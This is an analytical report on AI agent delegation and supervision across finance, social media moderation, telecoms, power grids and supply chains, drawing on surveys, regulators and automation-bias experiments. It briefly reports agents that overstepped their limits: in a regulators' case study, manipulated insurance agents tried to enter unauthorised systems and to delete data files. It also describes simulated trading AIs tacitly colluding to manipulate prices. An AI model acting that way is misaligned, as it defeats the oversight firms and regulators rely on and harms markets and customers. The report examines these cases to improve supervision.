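The evidence of restraint is stronger for decisions with large consequences. In Lewis Silkin's survey, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The refund firm, whose agent pays claims itself, would belong to this minority. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

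Most firms are withholding authority from the newer kind of agent, which plans its own steps towards a goal. Fast automated traders, by contrast, have operated in markets for years. The Financial Stability Board lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI in capital markets, and says that large asset managers and systematic trading firms adopted machine learning early.

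### Why other surveys disagree

Some surveys seem to show much more delegation than the UK one, and others much less. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covers both firms and regulators. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises what appears to be the same survey, in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage.

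Two Hong Kong surveys produced within a few months of each other gave quite different figures for the use of AI agents in finance. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports a Securities and Futures Commission survey of 20 large institutions and their licensed affiliates, in which 30% of institutions used agents and another 25% were piloting them. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports a survey by a research centre at the city's Academy of Finance, in which 13% used them. That survey ran from January to July and also involved interviews with technology providers.

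| Survey | Respondents | Use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, from Legal 500 | 105 UK firms | 80% had deployed agents |
| Global survey, from Burges Salmon | Financial firms worldwide | Over half experimenting, about 21% past the pilot stage |
| Securities and Futures Commission, from HK01 | 20 large institutions and 78 Hong Kong affiliates | 30% using, 25% piloting |
| Academy of Finance, from HK01 | Hong Kong financial institutions | 13% using, 56% planning to |

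The UK's 80% therefore doesn't mean that its financial firms are far ahead of those elsewhere. A bank that lets staff summarise documents with an agent counts as having deployed one, but it might not count as "past the pilot stage" in a survey about agents that carry out business processes. Burges Salmon suggests that most of the 21% are financial technology companies whose products have regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in, so firms can trust them with more autonomy in well-defined, repeatable tasks. A survey that included more of these companies would find more autonomous agents.

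Wording matters even more for autonomy. In a report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, cited by CIO Dive, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. An agent that sorts incoming emails without asking anyone has some autonomy, but few people would call that autonomy broad.

The consultancy EY found even more delegation in a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders across all industries. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% gave initiating financial transactions as an example. EY has an interest in finding that its clients need help with agents, and regulated firms answering their own regulator have an interest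 in describing their agents as assistants. Finance may be more cautious than other industries, but the comparison can't establish by how much.

### What firms understand and monitor

Most UK firms have the formal parts of supervision. Lewis Silkin reports that 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% have a central forum for governance or model risk. The survey found that human approval, pre-deployment reviews and vendor checks were common, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common.

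This is a poor match for agents, which can change after a firm has approved them. Suppose the refund firm tests its agent on 1,000 old claims before launch, and it gets 97% right. Three months later, the vendor replaces the underlying model and the firm connects the agent to a new customer database. The 97% result is then for a system the firm no longer uses. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's final guidance as saying that agents' capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

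Firms know less about the systems they buy than about those they build. For systems they developed themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with only 24% for third-party systems. For the most important third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. This weakness matters because third parties supply 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material.

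A firm may not need to understand how a model works internally. A clerk can tell that a parcel arrived, for example, without knowing how the AI agent concluded that it didn't. Firms at the Bank's roundtables favoured shifting from understanding models to monitoring outcomes, which would be reasonable if they monitored outcomes well. But the survey found that ongoing monitoring was one of the less common controls, so many firms may have given up the safeguard of understanding their models without building the monitoring to replace it.

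The survey records whether a control exists, not how many errors it misses. A firm that plants errors in its claims once a month to test its checks could be better supervised than one with a dashboard that nobody reads, though only the second has continuous monitoring. EY's survey has the same limitation. In it, 65% of organisations said they could stop an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents.

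Firms also depend on vendors they would struggle to leave. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the provider relationships that UK firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of AI models through programming interfaces account for 54%. Only a minority had tested a plan for leaving a provider. At the Bank of England (2026) roundtables, some participants expected switching to become harder as agents spread through their core processes. A dependent firm can still block individual decisions, such as a refund, but it is in a weak position to refuse an update that makes the agent worse.

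Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank of England cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider of critical software. This danger comes from ordinary dependence on a supplier and would exist even if no firm gave an AI agent any autonomy.

### When similar agents act together

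Even firms that supervise their own agents perfectly could miss a danger that arises between firms. Suppose 100 firms each have an agent that buys or sells $1 million of the same bond, with either choice equally likely. If the agents decide independently, most of their orders cancel out. If they use similar models and read the same news, their orders are more likely to point the same way. For *N* agents with orders of size *s*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two agents' choices, the typical net order (the root mean square) is

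*s* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose 100 firms each let an AI agent place a $1 million order, equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. The standard deviation of their combined net order is $10 million if the agents act independently, about $55 million if their orders have a correlation of 0.3, and $100 million if the agents are identical. Each firm sees only its own $1 million order. A supervisor who examines that order may find nothing wrong, because each sale can be a sensible response to bad news.

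The agents may then react to each other. If every 1% fall in the price leads them to sell enough to push it down by another *k*%, an initial fall of 1% grows to

1 / (1 − *k*) percent

The total is 2% when *k* is 0.5 and 5% when *k* is 0.8. When *k* reaches 1, the selling doesn't stop until other buyers step in or the exchange halts trading. Agents could also make markets calmer if enough of them buy whenever prices fall below what they consider fair. Estimating *k* for agents is difficult while so few firms let them trade.

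Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned on 30 June that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, and that they may require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Reuters reported in April that the Bank had told Parliament it would test for such herding.

Similar agents might also learn to cooperate at everyone else's expense. The Chinese article describes a Wharton School study that simulated AI programs trading with each other. The programs could end up manipulating prices without ever communicating, just by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not that it happens in real markets. If it did happen, each firm's records would show only a profitable agent.

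### Whether authorities can keep up

Central banks and regulators are responsible for problems between firms. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. Authorities still collect much of their data on fixed schedules and make decisions in committees. They also know less than the firms, because the firms have the models, the trading data and much of the skilled staff. Past crises are also a poor guide for an authority's own AI systems, since crises are rare and differ from one another.

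A bank run shows why speed matters. Suppose a bank holds cash and easily sold assets worth 20% of its deposits. If customers withdraw 1% of deposits a day, the authorities have 20 days to decide whether to lend it money. If customers use AI agents that watch for bad news and withdraw 5% an hour, the authorities have four hours. An authority that needs a day to examine the bank's accounts would finish in time in the first case but far too late in the second, even with equally competent staff.

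Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that even legitimate AI agents acting for retail customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He added that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer authorised the agent trying to use her account. Delaying withdrawals to check would slow a run, but it would also keep honest customers from their money.

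Danielsson proposes that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and set up emergency support that starts automatically. Automatic support would have helped in the four-hour case. But banks that know exactly when support will arrive may take more risk, and an automatic rule can respond badly to a crisis its designers didn't imagine. Authorities would also be delegating some of their own authority to a system that they would have to supervise.

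Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank of England has 2,000 AI agents across 5,800 employees and expects to reach 5,000 agents. These figures come from the Bank's chief technology officer, who was describing wider use of AI by staff. They give little guidance on the Bank's capacity to supervise markets, because an agent that drafts a supervisor's emails may save her time but doesn't help her see what trading agents are doing. The FCA is also investing in its own AI. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, justified this to Parliament by citing the roughly £15 billion that financial crime costs the UK each year.

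UK authorities have a more obvious problem with information, because the Bank and the FCA run their AI survey only once every two years. If the number of firms with broadly autonomous agents doubled every six months, it would grow from two in the 2026 survey to 32 by the next one. The Bank has other sources, including the AI Consortium, which it set up with the FCA to hear from industry. The consortium can warn of a change, but its warnings might not show how large the change is.

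### What regulators did in 2026

After the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank in January, regulators became more specific about AI agents, though UK regulators did so mainly by explaining how existing rules apply.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) set out 12 practices for firms in June and published the final version on 15 October. Four concern the governance of the whole organisation, such as the responsibility of a firm's board for AI strategy. The other eight follow a system through its life and include testing, human oversight and dependence on vendors. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and risk. It also describes an FSB case study in which a life insurer's testers could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent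 tried to delete data files.

The final version also dropped a guideline that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". CNA reports that the board now wants firms to recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This counts against the suggestion that firms can supervise agents much as they supervise staff. A new clerk who hears that refunds should be fast will assume she must still read the claims. An agent might not, though a spending limit in the payment software would still hold.

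Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's FCA, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI and would first use the ones it has. But software that gives general financial information instead of a personal recommendation is currently outside regulation, and Rathi thought Parliament might eventually need to reconsider this. On 30 October the FCA and three other regulators said jointly that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

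In a speech on 11 November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, also saw no need for new regulation. He treated AI agents as a new case of an old problem, in which the person who delegates a task and the one who carries it out want different things. His remedies were governance, transparency and making agents comply with current rules. These are better suited to a firm with one badly behaved agent than to a market where all the agents follow the rules but sell at the same time.

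Later that month the committee itself examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. It concluded that these agents could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures as their use expands in payments, trading and investment services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The warning concerns what further delegation could do, which is consistent with the low level of autonomy that firms reported a month earlier.

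None of this establishes how much supervision a firm needs for a given amount of delegation. The Financial Stability Board asks for oversight in proportion to risk and autonomy. Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls that match an agent's authority and potential impact, but does not require a human to approve every action. Both positions are consistent with the review calculations, but the refund firm could comply on paper with either ten reviewers or 47.

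Better records of failures would help regulators judge whether delegation has outrun supervision. On 19 October Rusu said that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for better incident reporting, monitoring and follow-up, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. From reports of near-misses, regulators could learn that agents at several firms are making the same mistake before it causes a large loss.

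The difficulty will be deciding which near-misses are significant. In EY's survey, 99% of organisations had experienced an agent problem or near-miss in the past year, but this included wrong actions they had blocked in time. An automated check that caught 267 wrong refunds a day would produce more than 97,000 reports a year from a single firm. If the FCA asked only for cases involving large sums, it would receive fewer reports but miss an agent that wrongly refused thousands of small claims for the same reason. A useful rule would have to count repeated errors together, and firms could apply it only if they kept records that let them identify the repetition.

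## Whether delegation has outrun supervision in energy, logistics and communications

Grid operators, like most financial firms, mainly use AI to advise the people who make decisions. Social media platforms delegate far more, and some now remove most rule-breaking posts without human review. Users can get mistaken removals reversed, but the platforms' records are too inconsistent to show how many mistakes they make. In supply chains, some companies already let AI agents negotiate with suppliers.

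All three sectors automated decisions long before they had AI agents. A warehouse might order 500 boxes whenever stock falls below 200, and a manager can check that fixed rule by reading it. If a learned system forecasts demand and sets the order size, she has to compare its forecasts with what customers bought. An agent might also choose the supplier, negotiate the price and place the order, so she would need to see those steps too.

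### Content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database and publish summary reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers the 630 million records that eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. TikTok recorded 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X recorded almost all of its decisions as manual, but it made them almost instantly, which is hard to reconcile with people reading the posts.

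The systems that moderate posts are mainly classifiers, which sort posts into categories, rather than agents. A removal takes effect immediately, but the decision can come late. At Pinterest, the median post had been up for 372 days when the decision was made. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a news video that reappears a week later has lost most of its audience.

According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. According to Drecksler (2026), Meta has cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, in line with its plan to shift moderation to AI.

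These cuts don't prove that people can no longer keep up. TikTok's systems made about 541,000 removals a day automatically. If its moderators shared these equally over a five-day week, each would have about 200 to check per working day, which would take less than three and a half hours at a minute per removal. TikTok could perhaps have people check every removal, if it had enough moderators for each language and gave them less other work. But they would then have less time for appeals, user reports and difficult cases, and checking removals would not reveal the harmful videos that the system left up.

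### Appeals and error rates

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, about 2.3 million of the 98 million automated removals in the following half-year would have been mistakes.

Appeals give a rough check on this claim. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles figures that the platforms reported for the second half of 2025. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints and reversed 46.2% of the decisions users had complained about, or about 7.1 million. Its summary report counted 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. The reversals were about 2.8% of that total, which is more than the 2.4% error rate that TikTok's claim implies, and some users with good cases presumably never complained.

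The two error rates don't cover exactly the same decisions. Some complaints may concern older removals or decisions that people made. TikTok's counts also differ. The public database contains only 169 million such actions, and if that number is right, TikTok reversed about 4.2%.

Across all the large platforms that disclosed outcomes, including online shops, 39.1% of complaints led to a full or partial reversal. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this is not the error rate for all decisions. YouTube's rate was 9.6%, which could mean that it makes better decisions or that its reviewers are more reluctant to reverse them. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints. These may reduce the number of bad appeals its reviewers have to handle, but they may also discourage users with good ones.

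The platform usually writes the rule, enforces it and hears the first appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. The people who hear an appeal need evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's concern that Meta made it difficult for users to explain why they disagreed with a decision. Meta denies breaking the law.

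Users who lose a complaint to a platform can take it to an independent body. In the second half of 2025 these bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. For the previous half-year, the Commission reported that 52% of decisions in disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok went against the platform. Users took only about one dispute to these bodies for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, so the cases are unlikely to be typical. The bodies also depend on the platforms for information. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that one body had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube had sent it no content.

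Complaints are better at exposing wrongful removals than missed violations. A user knows when her post disappears, but a harmful post that stays up has no obvious victim, so it goes unreported unless somebody comes across it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that the centre accepts disputes about both kinds of error.

Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation but a recall of 52%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system finds. Both figures can be true if violations are rare. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, a system with Facebook's reported performance would find 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 harmless posts. It would still classify 99.95% of all posts correctly, which rounds to 100%. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. The first figure is so low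 that YouTube probably calculated it differently.

Platforms now use a common reporting template, which the European Commission presents in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) as a way to compare the summary reports with the public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two and found large mismatches. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content under its own terms in its summary, while the database held about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but recorded no decision in the database as fully automated. X typically took 31 days to send a record after making a decision, and TikTok took almost 18.

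Content moderation has more public data than any other use of AI discussed here, but an outside auditor can't reliably tell from that data how many decisions a platform's AI makes alone. Delegation has therefore outrun outside supervision, even if the platforms' internal checks are better than their public records.

### Telecom networks

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, grades network autonomy from level 0, where people operate the network by hand, to level 5, where the network runs itself in all situations. In between, software first assists with repetitive tasks, then manages parts of the network under set conditions, and at level 4 makes decisions across several parts.

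These levels describe how people and software divide the work. An operator that moves from level 3 to level 4 has delegated more, but its supervision may have become better or worse. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many changes the software makes without approval, how many of them engineers later reverse, and how long they take to do so. Fixed rules can do some of the work at any level, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean more AI.

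An operator could reasonably let AI switch single mobile antennas on and off by itself while requiring approval for changes to the core network that connects them, whatever the network's overall level of autonomy. If AI switches off an antenna at night to save power and a crowd then arrives for a concert, software can switch it back on within minutes, although it can't recover an emergency call that failed in the meantime. Some network changes are harder to reverse because they cut off the connection that engineers need to reverse them, as happened in Facebook's 2021 outage.

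### Electricity grids

Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, so they have little time to correct a bad decision. For decades they have used optimisation software to choose which power plants to run so that the total cost is as low as possible. Engineers enter how much each plant can produce and how much power each line can carry, and they can check the software's answer against those limits.

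Machine learning systems now provide forecasts and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that give the Texas grid operator's staff real-time recommendations, while the staff make the decisions. But a forecast can influence the grid even if no AI controls a power plant. If it underestimates tomorrow's demand by 2,000 megawatts, the optimisation software will schedule too few plants, and the operator will have to rely on reserves.

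California's grid operator uses AI agents to review outage requests. Plant and line owners must ask before taking equipment out of service for repairs, because too many outages at once could leave an area short of power. The operator coordinates these requests for much of the western United States. It receives more than 500 a day for power plants and 200 for transmission lines, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. These figures come from a talk by the grid operator, which Khuhro reported in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. He is an executive at OATI, the company that built the agents.

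The agents analyse the next day's requests overnight, more than 500 in under eight minutes, and flag anomalies. Analysts can see the evidence and have the final say. Before the agents, analysts spent 40 hours on 700 requests, or about three and a half minutes each. If the agents do the routine checks, analysts can spend longer on the difficult requests. But if analysts spent only ten seconds on each unflagged request, they would have much less real authority, although they would still have the final say. How often analysts overrule the agents would help show which is happening, but Khuhro doesn't give a figure.

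When asked how they test for critical problems that a model misses, speakers at the same event recommended comparing the model with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. The grid operator could test both by planting flawed requests in a copy of the system.

Grid operators also have a good automated check that the refund firm lacks. Before acting on an agent's advice, they can simulate whether the grid would stay stable if a line or plant failed. Because the simulation calculates power flows from physical laws, it is less likely than a second language model to make the same mistakes as the agent. It could still repeat an error in the data. A researcher from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data could cause agents to give invalid answers and potentially lead to cascading failures.

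*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool from a US national laboratory that uses AI to help operators interpret alarms. Such a tool could have serious consequences without controlling any equipment, because an operator might not look at a critical alarm in time if the tool ranked it too low. The 2003 North American blackout spread partly because operators lacked working alarms.

When an automated trader sells power from a large battery, the battery's charge limits how quickly it can repeat a mistake. Suppose the trader empties the battery by selling 100 megawatt-hours at $30 each shortly before the price rises to $300. Nobody can take the power back, and the owner has missed out on $27,000, but the trader can't make the same mistake again until the battery recharges. The owner may also have to pay a penalty if it promised power it can no longer supply. A faulty automated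 share trader has no such physical limit, and its losses can grow for as long as it has money to trade.

### AI that controls equipment

The most detailed official advice on AI in power plants, water systems and factories is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The document treats learned models and agents separately from older automation such as fixed control routines.

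CISA describes predictive models as running closer to the equipment than language models do. Some modern controllers already run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Language models typically run in a company's business systems, sometimes using data from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for plant equipment, partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

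They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI changes control settings, a safety threshold or a separate sensor should trigger human intervention. This is more practical than asking an operator to approve thousands of small adjustments, but it relies on the owner choosing the right thresholds in advance.

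CISA wants to limit AI's access as well as its authority. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network. An AI system that predicts pump failures could then do its job without being able to switch the pumps off. Some new equipment comes with AI built in, so CISA also tells buyers to ask vendors where the AI is and to insist on being able to disable it.

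Even an AI system that only gives advice can overload the people who receive it. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 generators, ten of which are about to fail. It detects nine of the ten and raises a false alarm for 2% of the others, so about 20 of its 29 alarms are false. Engineers who inspect all 29 can prevent nine failures, but if they learn to expect false alarms, they may ignore the real ones. CISA therefore asks owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

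When AI performs badly, owners should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies share Bainbridge's worry that staff will lose the skills needed to do this. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear.

Owners can ignore this advice. In North America, mandatory standards for the security of the power grid come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). An opinion article in Energy Central points out that almost all of these standards were written before generative AI became important and neither permit nor forbid it. According to the article, utilities still aren't free to use AI wherever they like, because the rules for protecting grid systems apply. Those rules protect systems from attackers, but they don't necessarily establish how many of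 an AI agent's decisions a person must check.

### Supply chains

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the authority and autonomy of AI agents in supply chains. Authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that can place orders worth up to $100,000 for a retailer, but must ask a buyer before each one, has more authority and less autonomy than an agent that can order only carrier bags but never has to ask.

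The distinction helps determine how much supervision an agent needs. The first agent takes up the buyer's time with every order, while the second takes none but may order too many bags for months. If the buyer starts approving the first agent's orders without reading them, the agent gains autonomy while its authority stays the same.

Trumpler and colleagues propose scoring autonomy for each task, based on how much the user delegates to the agent, how much the two consult each other and how they collaborate. They want firms to repeat the measurement throughout an agent's life, because a classification made at launch can become outdated. This would suit a firm that gradually gives its agent more freedom, although the score would not measure whether the agent's decisions were good.

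As autonomy grows, an agent may also take over the planning. People still choose the goal, but the agent decides which tasks are needed to reach it. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut storage costs by 10%. It might order smaller amounts more often, or drop a supplier that sells only in bulk. The manager approved neither step, and she may not have realised that dropping a supplier was an option. She could require the agent to get approval before changing suppliers, but only if she foresees that it might do so.

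Trumpler and colleagues tested their score in a simulation of the beer game, a standard exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order stock from one another. They found only a weak link between autonomy and each firm's costs. More autonomy helped firms near the factory and harmed those near the customer. A firm could therefore see no harm from giving its agent more autonomy even as this raises another firm's costs, although a simple game is weak evidence about real supply chains.

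As with trading agents, checking each firm separately can miss a problem in this game. Suppose customers buy 10% more beer, and the agent at each of the four firms raises its own order by 1.2 times the percentage increase it sees. The retailer orders 12% more, the wholesaler 14.4%, the distributor 17.3% and the factory 20.7%. Each supervisor sees a modest overreaction that could pass for caution, but together the agents have more than doubled the original increase.

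Trumpler and colleagues write that adoption is outpacing governance, but their experiment doesn't test this claim because it measures autonomy and costs in a game. They cite Pactum AI as an example of adoption. Its agents automate many of the smaller supplier negotiations at large companies such as Walmart. An agent that makes the same bad concession to thousands of small suppliers could cost a company a great deal, even if each deal costs it little. A hard limit on price would contain that loss better than a buyer who reads each contract.

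Staff can usually cancel a purchase order until the supplier ships the goods, and they can easily change a route before the lorry leaves. Recovery is slower once many people and vehicles are in the wrong places, as Southwest Airlines found when its crew scheduling collapsed in December 2022. A logistics company therefore has more time to check an order for next month than a change to today's schedule, even if the same agent makes both.

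### Comparing the sectors

| Activity | What AI does | How fast it takes effect | Can people undo it? | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid outage review | Flags problems in requests | After an analyst decides | Usually, before the outage starts | Analysts |
| Control of equipment | Mostly predicts and advises, with some local control | Possibly before an operator notices | Settings, but not physical damage | Operators and separate safety systems |
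| Supply chain orders | Plans, negotiates and orders within limits | Hours to weeks | Usually, until goods ship | Buyers and planners |
| Telecom networks | From assistance to full control, depending on the level | Often immediately | Usually, unless engineers lose access | Network engineers |
| Content moderation | Removes most posts alone on some platforms | Immediately | Yes, but not the lost audience | Moderators and appeals bodies |

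The entries for supply chains and telecom networks describe only what such decisions usually involve, because determining how often AI makes them alone would require published figures for particular companies.

AI has the most independence where a single mistake is easiest to reverse, as supporters of gradual adoption would expect. Wrongly removing a video, for example, does less harm than wrongly opening a valve at a power plant. Supervision of platforms may still be inadequate, because they make a very large number of decisions and many people whose posts are removed never appeal.

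The comparison may also understate delegation outside communications, because EU law requires platforms to account for each post they remove, while retailers have no similar duty to publish each order their agents place.

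## Whether people notice the errors of systems that are usually right

The analysts who review outage requests for California's grid operator have the final say, but this protects the grid only if they notice when the agents are wrong. Psychologists have tested people on this kind of task since the early 1990s, at first on flight simulators. Participants missed many errors they had the information to catch. But in one of the best-known experiments, they did better overall with an imperfect machine than without one.

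### Monitoring while doing something else

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

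After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very well whether or not reliability varied. This fits the explanation in Parasuraman and Manzey's later review that complacency occurs when other work competes for attention.

If the result holds for refunds, a clerk who only reviews claims should catch more errors than one who also answers the phone. But half-hour sessions can't show that she would stay alert for a whole shift, and the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited suggests she might not. The experiment also compared steady reliability with varying reliability, so it doesn't establish that people check a better machine less carefully. Reviewers might also become less careful with a mediocre agent if it makes errors at a steady rate.

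### Missed events and wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students steered a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that their other instruments were always right.

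Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Psychologists call these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also followed wrong advice, which is called a commission error, an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student never did this, and almost a quarter did it all six times. Students with the aid thought it was fallible, estimating that about 82% of its advice was correct when the true figure was 94%.

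Some of the omission errors may have been reasonable. If an aid announces 94% of events, its silence is good evidence that nothing has happened, so a busy person can sensibly check the gauges less often. It is harder to defend following advice that a gauge on the same screen contradicts.

Yet the students with the aid got more events right overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have given no overall benefit if it had failed on about one event in five, although people might have watched such an unreliable aid more closely.

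This comparison counts every event equally. If a mistake on one of the 12 events had done more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. Similarly, whether a refund firm gains from an agent's recommendations depends on whether the agent errs on ordinary claims or the largest ones.

### Training, expertise and accountability

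Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick suggests that the conclusion about training is slightly too pessimistic. People trained specifically about automation bias followed wrong advice less often, but they missed just as many events that the system didn't announce. One possible reason is that people remember to check advice when they see it on a screen, but have nothing to prompt them when the system misses an event. The refund firm could therefore train its clerks to question the agent's recommendations, but the training would probably help little with claims that the agent never sends them.

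In the same experiment, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A firm therefore gains little by adding a second approver who trusts the first. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, which is a better arrangement than a crew sharing a cockpit, provided that neither person sees the other's answer before giving their own.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The result gives little support to the idea that a firm can make its clerks careful by having them sign for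 each decision.

When the pilots later explained their decisions, they also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. A firm investigating a wrong refund should therefore be wary when a clerk remembers seeing a signature, even if she is being honest. A log of the records she opened would be better evidence.

More recent evidence also suggests that expertise protects only partly against missing such errors. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts may rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

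### Whether a better machine makes a worse checker

For his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with help from AI, and varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and followed its recommendations more readily. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI.

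Aghion and Tirole's model predicts the loss of effort and is consistent with the loss of accuracy. A person who checks less saves time and trouble, so she may be better off even though her decisions are slightly worse. Her employer gets only the worse decisions. Where an AI system decides most cases alone, its own accuracy matters much more than its effect on reviewers, so Dell'Acqua's result doesn't mean that firms should buy worse AI.

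A 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. With more automation, performance tended to be better while the machine worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People also tended to understand less about what was going on (−0.29). These problems were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. This suggests that a refund agent that sets out the tracking record and the customer's earlier claims would be safer than one that also recommends a decision.

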